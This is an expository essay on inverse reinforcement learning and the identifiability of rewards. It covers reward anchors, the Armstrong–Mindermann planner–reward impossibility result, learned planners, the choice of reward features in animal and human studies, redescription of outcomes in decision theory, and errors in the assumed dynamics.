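Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction online, which used giving up as its anchor. It assumed that readers who stop get a reward of 0 from then on, whatever chapter they have reached. An anchor that is wrong by the same amount in every state is harmless, since it only shifts all the rewards by a constant. But if stopping at a cliffhanger is more unpleasant than stopping after a dull chapter, the inferred reward for reading on will also be wrong. The model would still fit the readers' choices perfectly, so the data would not reveal the mistake. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. In some problems, setting an anchor also assumes the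 answer. At the three-state fork, the only thing the animal can do at a patch is eat, so an anchor there would set the value of the food, which is what the observer wanted to find out.

A second remedy is to restrict what the reward can depend on. If it depends only on the state, the pleasant path is impossible, and the 71 per cent implies that nuts are worth exactly 1 more than berries. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. Cao and colleagues show that a reward of this kind exists only if a single set of values satisfies

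σ log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, b)] V(s′)

for every state and every pair of actions. With three or more actions there are more independent equations than unknowns, so most policies would refute the restriction.

Even a reward that depends only on the state may not be fully identified. The animal is always at the fork first and at a patch second, so adding 1 to the worth of being at the fork and subtracting 1/0.9 from the worth of each food does not change its behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that, when actions have definite or sufficiently varied results, such a reward is identified up to a constant unless the states have this kind of fixed order.

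Rawat and Rust describe a simulation by Fu and colleagues (2018) in which such a restriction helped. A program learned from recorded examples to make a four-legged robot walk, and the experimenters then disabled two of the robot's legs. The robot failed completely with a method whose learned reward had absorbed the original dynamics, but it developed a new crawling gait with a method that separates the reward from a shaping term. The theoretical guarantee for the second method requires that each action's result is certain and that the true reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust note that these conditions rarely hold in economics, where the costs and benefits people face usually depend on what they do.

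A known deadline can also help. On the last step before it, an agent considers only the immediate reward and any final payoff, and each earlier step adds one more step to consider. If the reward stays the same throughout and the analyst knows the final payoff, the analyst can use changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches to separate immediate reward from future value. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the agent can reach every state and its actions lead to a sufficiently varied mix of states.

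The remaining remedy is to observe behaviour under the same reward in two settings. At the fork, the experimenter could reroute the paths and count the animal's choices. If it now goes right on 29 per cent of visits, the two percentages give two equations, and solving them shows that nuts are worth 1 more than berries and that the paths are equally pleasant. Cao and colleagues' general theorem covers two agents who have the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics. If the two settings differ enough, in a sense they define precisely, then either exactly one reward fits both policies, up to a constant, or no reward does.

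If no reward fits the data, at least one of the assumptions is false, and it may be the assumption that the reward was the same in both settings. For example, an animal might well like a path less after the experimenter has dug it up. The theorem also requires the analyst to know both discount factors and both sets of dynamics, and identifying a discount factor is itself hard.

Two settings are not always enough to identify the reward. The rerouted fork fails Cao and colleagues' condition because the animal still can never choose between the fork and a patch, so the worth of being at the fork remains undetermined. When two settings satisfy the condition but are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two environments in which a teacher demonstrates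 optimal behaviour to a learner. Every reward that fits the demonstrations in the first environment also fits those in the second, but some rewards fit only those in the second. A learner who sees only the second, less informative environment can therefore infer a reward that fails in the first.

### When the planner is unknown too

The discussion so far assumes that the analyst knows the agent's planner, the function that turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without this knowledge, any reward fits any policy. Observing the agent in more environments does not resolve this ambiguity, because a planner can turn the same reward into any behaviour in each new environment.

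Being unable to tell rewards apart is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. The regret of a course of action is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible result under the person's true reward. If all rewards remain possible, then for any course of action, however cautious, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

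Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest hypothesis fails here, even if that is how scientists choose among the endless hypotheses that fit their data. They use three planner–reward pairs that they call degenerate, and assume that the agent always takes the same action in a given state.

| What the agent wants | How it plans | How well it does by its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every reward is 0 | It follows the observed policy whatever the reward is | Perfectly, since nothing matters to it |
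| To do what it does: 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Perfectly |
| To avoid what it does: −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | As badly as possible, at every step |

An animal that always takes the right-hand path may be indifferent to everything, may love taking that path, or may hate taking it and always choose what it likes least. The third animal minimises the negative of the reward that the second maximises, so the two changes of sign cancel out. All three explanations will always make the same predictions.

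Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length. Adding a few lines of code that apply the planner to the reward turns any planner-reward pair that fits the policy into a program for the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few more lines also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so those pairs are among the simplest that fit.

This holds even if the shortest description of someone's behaviour computes it from their real reward and real habits of thought. The degenerate planner can contain that whole computation, plus one line that sets the person's reward to zero. Reversing the signs of the real reward and planner adds just as little to the description.

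Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, and they give arguments but no proof. Their main argument is that a reasonable pair must specify where and by how much the person errs, and the policy does not contain that information. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each price reflects the digits and how much reflects a liking for the goods. People also disagree about such judgements. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people, after hearing an argument for the other side, change their minds about which choice is rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. This seems a good reason to expect extra complexity, but the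 main conclusion doesn't need it, because we cannot use simplicity to choose between the pairs even if they are equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. One penalises slow programs. This would count against the agent that loves whatever it does, because it has to work out its policy once for every available action before it can choose, but they sketch a way to write the program that avoids nearly all the extra work. Another measure requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest could still meet this requirement, and nothing suggests that the reasonable pair would be simpler than such a mixture.

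Evidence from outside the behaviour can help distinguish rewards that simplicity cannot. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it, but Bob has been betting as if he holds them. Alice calls the bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she is ahead. Or perhaps she wants the exact opposite, to flatter Bob by losing, and judges from his confidence that she is behind. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, provided that we knew what its variables stood for. For a human Alice, we would need to know what her brain activity represents. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but to learn anything from that we would have to assume that she then acts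 sensibly on what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort *normative* because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and how foolishly they pursue it, and that these judgements often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot justify these judgements, people must share some normative assumptions.

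### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as they could. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and trained a neural network to imitate that planning. This assumption alone does not rule out an agent that consistently minimises the opposite reward, so they added a second, either that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To apply the assumption of near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then let it adjust to the person's behaviour.

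Shah and colleagues simulated the people so that they would know the people's true rewards. The simulated people moved around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The network learned from 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with the true reward, and the network inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. The version that started from optimal planning also trained on 7,000 simulated demonstrations by an optimal agent. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

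| What the analyst assumed about planning | Average true reward earned |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67% |
| The person follows the softmax rule | 80% |
| Learned planner, with the true reward known in most tasks | 90% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 86% |
| Learned planner, with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, although it took thousands of demonstrations, which Shah and colleagues admit would be hard to collect from real people. Without the optimal starting point, however, the inferred reward was worthless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect. Yet on new grids, with the walls moved and the rewards unchanged, this version predicted actions best for all twelve types of agent. For an optimal agent, it predicted 72 per cent of actions, against 64 per cent for the version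 that started from optimal. An analyst who chose the method that best predicted actions would therefore have chosen the one with the worthless reward.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their own success, because a neural network only approximates planning. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the reward inferred for an optimal agent earned 98 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from approximation far outweighs the benefit of learning, but their full results are more favourable to learning. When the otherwise optimal agent chose noisily, the exact calculation earned only 9 per cent, and over all twelve types of agent it averaged 72 per cent, well below the learned planners. Exact planning was better when the analyst already had roughly the right model of the agent, and learning was safer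 otherwise.

These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the learned planners relied on the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are necessary. The experiment suggests that assuming near-optimal behaviour can be enough, at least with thousands of demonstrations from simulated agents that make only mild mistakes in small grids. Real people's choices alone cannot show whether they are close enough to optimal for the same assumption to work.

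## What the reward is allowed to depend on

An observer who knows how an animal plans must still decide what the animal's reward can depend on. The observer chooses the states, which determine which situations count as different, and the reward features, which determine which properties of those situations can affect reward. Within a single setting, no other assumption does more to make a reward hypothesis testable.

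Consider again the fork with a meal one step away on the near path and three steps away on the far path. Suppose both patches hold the same food, and let reward attach only to food, with one positive weight w. With γ = 0.9,

Q(near) − Q(far) = 0.9w − 0.729w = 0.171w

This difference is positive for every positive w, so under the softmax rule the animal must take the near path more than half the time. If it takes each path equally often, the reward hypothesis and the other assumptions cannot all be true.

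The number of visits the observer needs to detect this depends on how much the animal wants food, w, compared with the noise in its choices, σ. If w is ten times σ, the model predicts 85 per cent near visits, and 50 near visits out of 100 would be almost impossible. If w equals σ, it predicts 54 per cent, and the observer would need several hundred visits to tell that from an even split. The observer therefore needs some reason, such as the animal's hunger, to think that w is not tiny.

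In the original version of this example, the model gave each of the two patches its own reward weight. An even split could not refute the model, because two free weights can match any split.

Adding a feature to the one-weight model also removes the refutation. Suppose the far patch offers shelter, which the animal enjoys on arrival and values at u. The far path is now worth 0.729(w + u), which equals the near path's 0.9w when u is about 0.23w. That value of u explains the even split, and other values explain any other split. But the observer can test this explanation by removing the shelter, after which the animal should favour the near path. A model with a separate reward for each patch makes no such prediction, because it doesn't specify what the animal likes about the far one.

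The same reasoning applies to larger problems. With everything else fixed, a reward with k weights can produce at most a k-dimensional family of policies. If a policy has more than k free numbers, the model rules out most policies.

A short list of features is useful only if it includes what the agent cares about. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Abbeel and Ng (2004) for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Equal feature totals give equal rewards whatever the weights are, so a program that matches an expert's discounted total of every feature does just as well as the expert, even though the weights remain unidentified. The guarantee fails if the expert also cared about something not on the list.

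### Temperature and its rate of change

Yamaguchi and colleagues were unusually explicit about these choices in their study of the worm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, and placed 80 to 150 at a time on a plate without food that was warmer at one end. The plates covered three ranges, 14–20°C, 17–23°C and 20–26°C, and software tracked the worms for an hour. Fed worms gathered near 20°C, while starved worms avoided it.

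The researchers defined a worm's state as the temperature it was experiencing and how fast that temperature was changing. They left out its position on the plate because a worm cannot perceive where it is or the temperature elsewhere. They included the rate of change because earlier recordings had shown that the temperature-sensing AFD neurons respond to it.

Their model has no list of actions. A worm that makes no effort keeps moving in roughly the same direction, with some random variation, and steering away from that course has a cost. The researchers call this effortless movement the passive dynamics, p, and the policy is

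π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) · exp(v(s′))

where v(s′) is the value of the next state. Worms therefore enter valuable states more often than inertia alone would take them there. The researchers divided the possible states into a grid and estimated v for each square, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring squares. In simulated data, where they knew the true v, this smoothing cut the error by 88 per cent.

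For fed worms, the most valuable state was a steady 20°C. They favoured warming below 20°C and cooling above it. They also favoured steady temperatures in general, so they sometimes moved along a line of constant temperature. For starved worms, 20°C was less valuable than the temperatures around it, and the direction of change did not seem to guide their escape. The researchers concluded that starved worms use only the current temperature. This fits the worms' escape but not all of their movement, because they also favoured steady temperatures, and that preference depends on the rate of change.

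To test the choice of state, the researchers refitted the model with temperature alone. The model with both variables predicted fed worms' movements in held-out data significantly better (p = 0.0002). They report this comparison only for fed worms, so the conclusion about starved worms is based on the shape of the estimated function.

The function v includes future reward, so the comparison does not show that a cold worm finds warming up rewarding. Suppose a worm gets reward only for being at 20°C. At 18°C, a worm that is warming up will soon collect that reward and a worm that is cooling down will not, so the warming worm is in a more valuable state even though both are getting the same reward now. A reward for temperature alone could therefore produce the pattern the researchers found in v. They did calculate a reward function from v, but they drew their main conclusions from v and presented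 them as findings about the worms' strategy. The comparison is good evidence that the state should include the rate of change, but much weaker evidence that the reward should depend on it.

In another check, simulated worms that followed the fitted model gathered near 20°C, so the model reproduces the behaviour it was fitted to. The researchers also scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times, and the scrambled data almost never gave patterns as strong as the real ones (p < 0.001). This rules out aimless wandering as the explanation, but a different set of features could still explain the patterns. A strain lacking a type of neuron that seems to play no part in this behaviour gave much the same results as normal worms.

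The most informative evidence came from worms without AFD neurons. They headed for colder temperatures, and the rate of change no longer had any visible effect on v. The researchers had included the rate of change in the state because AFD neurons respond to it, so this result supports their choice with evidence from outside normal worms' behaviour.

Including the rate of temperature change in the model let the researchers compare several ways a worm might reach a target temperature, which a model with temperature alone could not have distinguished. The worm might prefer temperatures near the target, prefer warming whenever it is below the target and cooling whenever it is above, or adjust its preferred rate of change to its distance from the target. The fed worms' results looked most like the third.

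The choice of variables also excluded some explanations. If a fed worm loses interest in 20°C as it gets hungry during the hour without food, the model can only average its early and late preferences. Researchers who study mice have relaxed this restriction by fitting rewards that switch or depend on the animal's history. The worm model also provides little information about sharp turns, because they made up only a small part of the data.

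### Points, goals and habits

Even when an experimenter rewards people with points, their choices suggest that a reward hypothesis needs other features too. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed experiments in which people learned by trial and error how many points different symbols tended to earn. During learning, each symbol always appeared with the same partner. Later, people chose between symbols from different pairs.

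One symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time, averaging 2.5, and was the worse of its pair. Another gave 1 point three quarters of the time, averaging 0.75, and was the better of its pair. Across eight versions of the experiment, with 800 participants in total, people chose the first symbol over the second only 42 per cent of the time, although its average was more than three times as high.

One explanation, called range adaptation, is that people rescale each outcome by the best and worst outcomes in its context:

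rescaled reward = (r − min) / (max − min)

Rescaling turns both ten points in the first pair and one point in the second into 1, so the two symbols are worth 0.25 and 0.75, and the second looks better. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* explained similar choices by combining this rescaling with a tendency to judge outcomes against a reference point.

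Molinaro and Collins proposed instead that people find it rewarding to reach a goal, which in these tasks is to get the best outcome available. Their reward is

ω · g + (1 − ω) · r

where g is 1 if the person reached the goal and 0 otherwise, r is the number of points on a comparable scale, and ω is the weight the person gives to the goal. Both models reproduced the main patterns in three existing data sets. The goal model fitted better in two, and range adaptation was slightly ahead in the third. For that third data set, an earlier model that mixed rescaled and plain rewards is mathematically equivalent to the goal model, so no analysis of those choices could separate the two theories.

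Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment to tell range adaptation and goals apart. Fifty people learned about two groups of three symbols, and the symbols in each group gave about 14, 50 and 86 points. Some trials offered all three symbols in a group. Many others paired the first group's middle symbol with only its worst one, or the second group's middle symbol with only its best one. Both groups had the same range, so range adaptation implies that people will value the two middle symbols equally. The goal model implies that they will prefer the first group's middle symbol, because it was more often the best option available.

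When people had to choose between the middle symbols, they chose the first 76 per cent of the time. They also rated it at 56 points on average and the other at 39, although both gave about 50. The goal model best described about 83 per cent of participants, and range adaptation about 9 per cent. A second sample showed the same pattern.

The result depends on an assumption about states. Range adaptation predicts equal values only if people treat all three symbols as one context, even when just two are on offer. If they treat each pair as a separate context, it makes the same prediction as the goal model. Molinaro and Collins ran a control experiment that kept the unavailable symbol and its outcome on the screen to encourage people to think of the three together. The preference remained, which makes it less likely that people treated each pair separately, although we can't directly observe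 how they divided up the task.

*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) explains such preferences without changing the reward. In its model, people learn how much reward each symbol gives and also form a habit of repeating past choices. A symbol's habit strength rises towards 1 each time the person chooses it and falls towards 0 each time they choose its partner. The softmax rule uses the sum of value and habit strength. This model fit best in 13 of 15 data sets, covering about 700 people.

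One of their experiments tested habit against the other explanations. It used two symbols that each paid out 70 per cent of the time, but one had been paired with a weaker symbol during learning. The goal model and a model of relative value both predict that people will prefer the symbol with the weaker partner, and they usually do. But when people had seen that pair only 30 times during learning and the other pair 50 times, just 29 per cent preferred it. They instead favoured the symbol they had chosen more often.

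Wagner and colleagues did not refit the experiment with the two middle symbols, but habit would probably explain that result too. Anyone choosing well would have picked the first middle symbol whenever it appeared with the worst one, and would rarely have picked the second when it appeared with the best. People's ratings don't settle whether habit is the explanation either, since Wagner and colleagues found that people rated equally good symbols higher when they had chosen them more often.

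If people choose from habit, they may want only points, and an analyst who inferred a separate reward for reaching goals would be wrong. The goal model changes the reward feature, while the habit model changes only the choice rule. Evidence across many data sets now favours habit, but the goal model fit better in one of Wagner and colleagues' own tasks. A person could also both choose from habit and value reaching goals.

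### Redescribing outcomes

Philosophers have long argued about whether a theory of choice may add features to explain away choices that don't fit it. The theory is usually expected utility theory, in which a person assigns each outcome a number, its utility u, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who takes the medium slice of cake when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the slices by themselves can produce both choices, since the first requires medium to rank above small and the second requires the reverse. The contradiction disappears if we describe the medium slice as "the second largest" in the first case and "the largest" in the second, and suppose that a polite guest avoids taking the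 largest.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a harder example, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Expected utility theory does not allow this. In both cases the safer option is better only if

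0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0)

so a person must choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times, unless they are indifferent.

The usual redescription adds regret to getting nothing in the first choice, because the person turned down a certain fortune. "Nothing, with regret" can then have a lower utility than plain "nothing". But the regret has to be severe. If u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.5, the person prefers the riskier option in the second choice, but prefers the safer one in the first only if nothing with regret has a utility below −4, which makes the regret more than four times as bad as winning 100 million is good.

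Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that, without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, decision theory "becomes empty". The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This constraint would allow a distinction based on politeness, but not one invented merely to fit the choices.

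Baccelli and Mongin find this limit unclear, because "rational" could mean that the person's choices are consistent given what they want, or that what they want is itself justified. The philosopher James Dreier also objects that politeness might make the guest's choices rational even if this guest was not being polite. Baccelli and Mongin prefer to distinguish outcomes only when the person actually has a preference between them, and to use Broome's principle when finding out is impractical. But someone inferring rewards doesn't yet know the person's actual preferences. We could ask a guest about politeness, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that someone facing Allais's choices would recognise the distinction between the two kinds of nothing.

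Baccelli and Mongin mainly object that the usual redescriptions are unfinished. Someone who takes 100 million for certain might regret missing 500 million, yet the standard account attributes regret only to the person who gets nothing. Often, too, a redescription merely stops a principle from applying. Once the guest's slices are described differently on the two plates, the plates no longer have a slice in common, so a principle of consistency doesn't apply. They would accept a redescription only if it still worked once developed into a full theory, preferably one that implies the puzzling choices.

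Sen's example partly passes this test. Economists have developed theories of choice under social rules that can accommodate the guest, although the principle of consistency survives only because it doesn't apply. Allais's example fails. In each choice, the person draws one of 100 balls. Balls 1 to 10 pay 500 under the riskier option, ball 11 pays nothing, and the other 89 pay the same under both options. If the person draws one of those 89, they have no reason to regret not choosing the other option. The remaining 11 give the same reasons for regret in both choices, so standard theories of regret predict that the person will choose the same way twice.

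Theories of disappointment predict the choices better because they compare what someone gets with what their own option promised. The riskier option is worth 139 million on average in the first choice and 50 million in the second, so getting nothing is more disappointing in the first. But these theories violate the principle that the redescription was meant to save, that an outcome shared by both options should not affect the choice between them. In an earlier paper, *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) argued that feelings such as regret belong in the evaluation of an outcome and not in its definition.

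In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects any substantive limit on redescription. He thinks a utility function should represent everything a person cares about, including things it is irrational to care about. Suppose someone pays to get one of two outcomes that reason requires us to value equally. Broome's principle would keep this preference out of the utility function, even though the preference plainly explains the payment. Schwarz accepts that, without such a limit, expected utility theory by itself predicts no behaviour, and he suggests that those who want predictions restrict the utility function.

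For someone studying behaviour, Schwarz's objection to Broome is convincing, because animals and people may want things they have no good reason to want. But it doesn't weaken Baccelli and Mongin's demand for a developed theory. They were concerned with what is rational, and they compare giving an undeveloped redescription to dismissing a failed scientific test without explaining it. "The guest avoids the largest slice out of politeness" is a better hypothesis than "The guest likes whichever slice the guest takes" because it makes new predictions about other occasions, such as that the guest will take the largest slice when everyone else has already eaten.

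### Choosing features on principle

A reward feature is easier to defend if there is evidence, apart from the choices it has to explain, that the agent can detect it. It should also carry the same weight wherever it occurs, so that an experimenter can move it and see whether the choices follow. For example, if an animal keeps choosing a far patch that has shelter, an experimenter can move the shelter to test whether it explains the choice. A general liking for the far patch can't be tested this way because it is tied to that patch. Foraging biologists often start from a currency such as energy gained, which they can justify by its contribution to survival and reproduction.

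Brain measurements can offer a further check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divided the spontaneous behaviour of mice into ten short movements, called syllables, and treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action. The average rewards it inferred correlated at about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals related to reward. This is some evidence that the inferred rewards are more than a summary of behaviour. But the correlation accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation, and dividing the behaviour differently might have produced an equally strong one.

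Some researchers try to avoid choosing features by hand. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) automatically selects a few features from a collection of nonlinear functions of the state. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) replaces the usual weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn many kinds of relationships between its inputs and the reward. The analyst still chooses those inputs.

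More flexible functions can reveal rewards that a weighted sum would miss. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed how people moved among the exhibits in a museum room. The inferred reward depended on combinations of distances to different exhibits, not just on each distance separately. But a visitor who was just following a friend would also have appeared to want particular combinations of distances if the model had no information about the friend.

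Changing the inputs to an already flexible network can improve its predictions. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* used networks to predict people's choices among four actions. Letting the network use what it had learned about all four actions, including those the person had not chosen, raised its accuracy from 60.8 to 65.4 per cent.

At the fork, a network whose only input is the food at each patch must give both patches the same reward, because they hold the same food. As long as that reward is positive, a clear preference for the far path refutes the model, however many layers the network has. If the analyst adds the patch's location as an input, the network can fit any split between the paths. It will then give the far patch a higher reward without showing whether the animal likes the shelter, the view or something else found only there. It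 therefore cannot predict what the animal will do when someone moves the shelter.

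## How the environment works and what the agent could have done

To predict an agent's behavior from a reward, the analyst needs to know which actions were possible and where each one leads. For now, we assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly, so any error is in the analyst's model.

Take the fork at which an animal splits its visits evenly between a near patch, one step away, and a far patch, three steps away. Suppose the observer measured the far path on a map and missed a detour, so that the trip really takes five steps. The equation for equal values becomes

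γ · r_near = γ⁵ · r_far

and the ratio r_far / r_near is 1/γ⁴. With γ = 0.9, the far food is worth 1.52 times the near food, not 1.23 times. Both models fit the even split perfectly, so the animal's choices can't reveal the mistake. A three-step path that ends in food on only 81 per cent of trips would also give 1.52.

### Time spent in a place

The simplest way to guess what an agent likes is to add up the time it spends with each thing. *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* includes this rule among its models of how people judge another agent's preferences. The rule does not account for how the environment works. An agent may spend a lot of time in a state because the state is rewarding, but also because it is easy to reach or hard to leave.

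Suppose an animal wanders between a meadow and a thicket and has no preference between them. Undergrowth in the thicket slows it down, so it has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each minute, compared with 30 per cent in the meadow. In the long run it spends 75 per cent of its time in the thicket, and the counting rule wrongly implies that it likes the thicket three times as much as the meadow.

IRL can avoid this mistake because it compares the real animal with a simulated one in the same environment. With the right dynamics, a simulated animal with no preferences also spends 75 per cent of its time in the thicket, so the analyst doesn't need a preference to explain the real animal's behaviour. But if the analyst assumes a 30 per cent chance of leaving either place, the simulated animal spends only half its time in the thicket. The analyst then raises the thicket's reward to account for the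 difference.

Small errors in the dynamics can add up over a long future. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a program that learns from how often an expert visits each state, when the expert's environment differs from the program's own. They proved that the mismatch costs the program at most

γ / (1 − γ)² · (largest reward) · d

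in total reward, where d is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, summed over next states. At γ = 0.9, this guarantees something only if d is below about 0.22, since otherwise the bound exceeds the largest loss that is possible anyway. At γ = 0.999, the figure in the Brisbane clinic study, d would have to be below about 0.002. Staff estimates such as 55 per cent and 15 per cent are unlikely to be that accurate. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual damage may be much smaller, but far-sighted models offer little protection against rough dynamics.

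An animal's track at sea depends on currents as well as on its own swimming. In *Atlantic Leatherback Migratory Paths and Temporary Residence Areas*, Fossette, Girard and colleagues (2010) followed 16 leatherback turtles by satellite. They found 22 residence areas, defined as squares of one degree of latitude by one of longitude where a turtle spent at least 90 hours. The turtles swam slowly in these areas, along winding paths and with shallow dives, which suggests that they were feeding. But their routes and residence areas also resembled the tracks of drifting buoys, so currents may explain some of the time they spent there. The researchers subtracted estimated currents from the turtles' movements to find out how they were swimming, but they could not do this for turtles that stayed within 10 degrees of the equator, where the method of estimating currents fails.

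Currents can also hide a preference. *Navigating uncertain waters*, a review of research on seals and their relatives, points out that an animal feeding on the seabed may have to swim against the current to stay in place. An analyst who assumed still water would think the animal was resting and miss the effort it was making to stay there.

### Movement without a goal

Some models build the environment's pull into the inference. They start from *passive dynamics*, the movement expected of an agent with no goal, and infer reward from departures from it. The worm model of Yamaguchi and colleagues is one of them. Rearranging its formula for the policy π shows how to read the value v of a state from π and the passive dynamics p. For any two next states x and y,

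v(x) − v(y) = log [π(x | s) / p(x | s)] − log [π(y | s) / p(y | s)]

The agent values a state more highly if it enters that state more often than the baseline predicts. Suppose an animal turns left at a junction on 60 per cent of visits. If an animal with no goal would turn left half the time, this one values the left side more, by 0.41. But if the path bends so that an animal with no goal would turn left 75 per cent of the time, the same behaviour implies that this one values the right side more, by 0.69.

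The baseline matters again when the analyst converts values into rewards. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a value function may hold only for dynamics similar to those in which the analyst estimated it, while a reward function can be reused in others. That is a good reason to want the reward, but the formula for it is

r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s′ | s) · exp(v(s′))

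which contains p as well. A mistake in the baseline therefore affects the reward both directly and through v.

Nobody has observed a worm with no goals, so Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that random disturbances to its movement follow a normal distribution, which they say was a free choice. They set the size of the disturbances by trying different values and keeping those that best predicted held-out parts of the worms' tracks. This is a sensible way to get good predictions, but it doesn't show how a worm without goals would move, because the tracks came from worms pursuing their goals.

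The choice of baseline had a larger effect in Schafer, Wikle and Hooten's (2020) *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, which reanalysed films of guppies in a square tank. In each of 26 trials, another team had released ten fish of the same sex in one corner, with gravel and shade in the opposite corner. The films ran at ten frames a second, and the data stopped when the first fish reached the shade.

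The model described each fish by two angles: how far it would have to turn to match the group's average direction, and how far to face the shelter. The researchers estimated a *cost-to-go* for each combination of angles, which is the total future cost the fish expects from there, so a low cost-to-go means a high value. The cost-to-go was lowest when a fish was roughly aligned with the group, and it was about the same for directions from 15 degrees on one side to 45 degrees on the other. It depended less sharply on the angle to the shelter and was lowest when the fish was heading about 45 degrees away from the shelter. The researchers concluded that guppies value moving together more than heading for shelter.

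In the first version of the passive dynamics, a fish with no goal is equally likely to go from any pair of angles to any other between one frame and the next. This baseline cancels out of the formula for the policy, so the model amounts to the rule of counting visits. Apart from some statistical smoothing, the estimated cost of a state is minus the logarithm of how often the fish entered it, plus a constant.

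The researchers also tried a second baseline, in which each angle changes at random with a standard deviation of 90 degrees per frame. They chose this wide spread so that every transition in the data would be possible. The results were similar, which they took as a sign that the choice of baseline made little difference. However, the two baselines differ little for the small turns a fish can make in a tenth of a second. Under the second, a change of 20 degrees in either angle is still 98 per cent as likely as no change.

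Neither baseline allows for inertia. Ten fish that leave the same corner together may stay aligned for a while because each keeps its heading. The model also leaves out the walls, and a fish that follows a wall out of the corner is heading about 45 degrees away from the shelter whether or not it wants to get there. Some preference for alignment is still likely, because other studies have found that guppies respond to one another, but the comparison with shelter is much less secure. The method did recover the true costs in a simulation of flocking, but the researchers had given it the true passive dynamics.

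### Which options the agent had

The softmax rule also has a baseline, because an agent that values all its actions equally takes each equally often. The list of available actions therefore affects the inferred reward. Economists' models allow this list to differ between states, and Rawat and Rust write A(s) for the actions possible in state s, but whoever builds the model still has to specify which actions the list includes.

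Suppose that floods block the far path on a third of the animal's visits to the fork, and that the observer doesn't know this. The animal has to go to the near patch on those visits, so an even split overall means that it takes the far path on 75 per cent of the other visits. With the near food's worth as the unit and the noise σ at 0.1, the far food is then worth 1.39, not 1.23. The Brisbane clinic model has the same weakness, since it assumes that every patient with an appointment could have attended. If some patients could not get to the hospital that day, the model would treat their absence as evidence about what they wanted.

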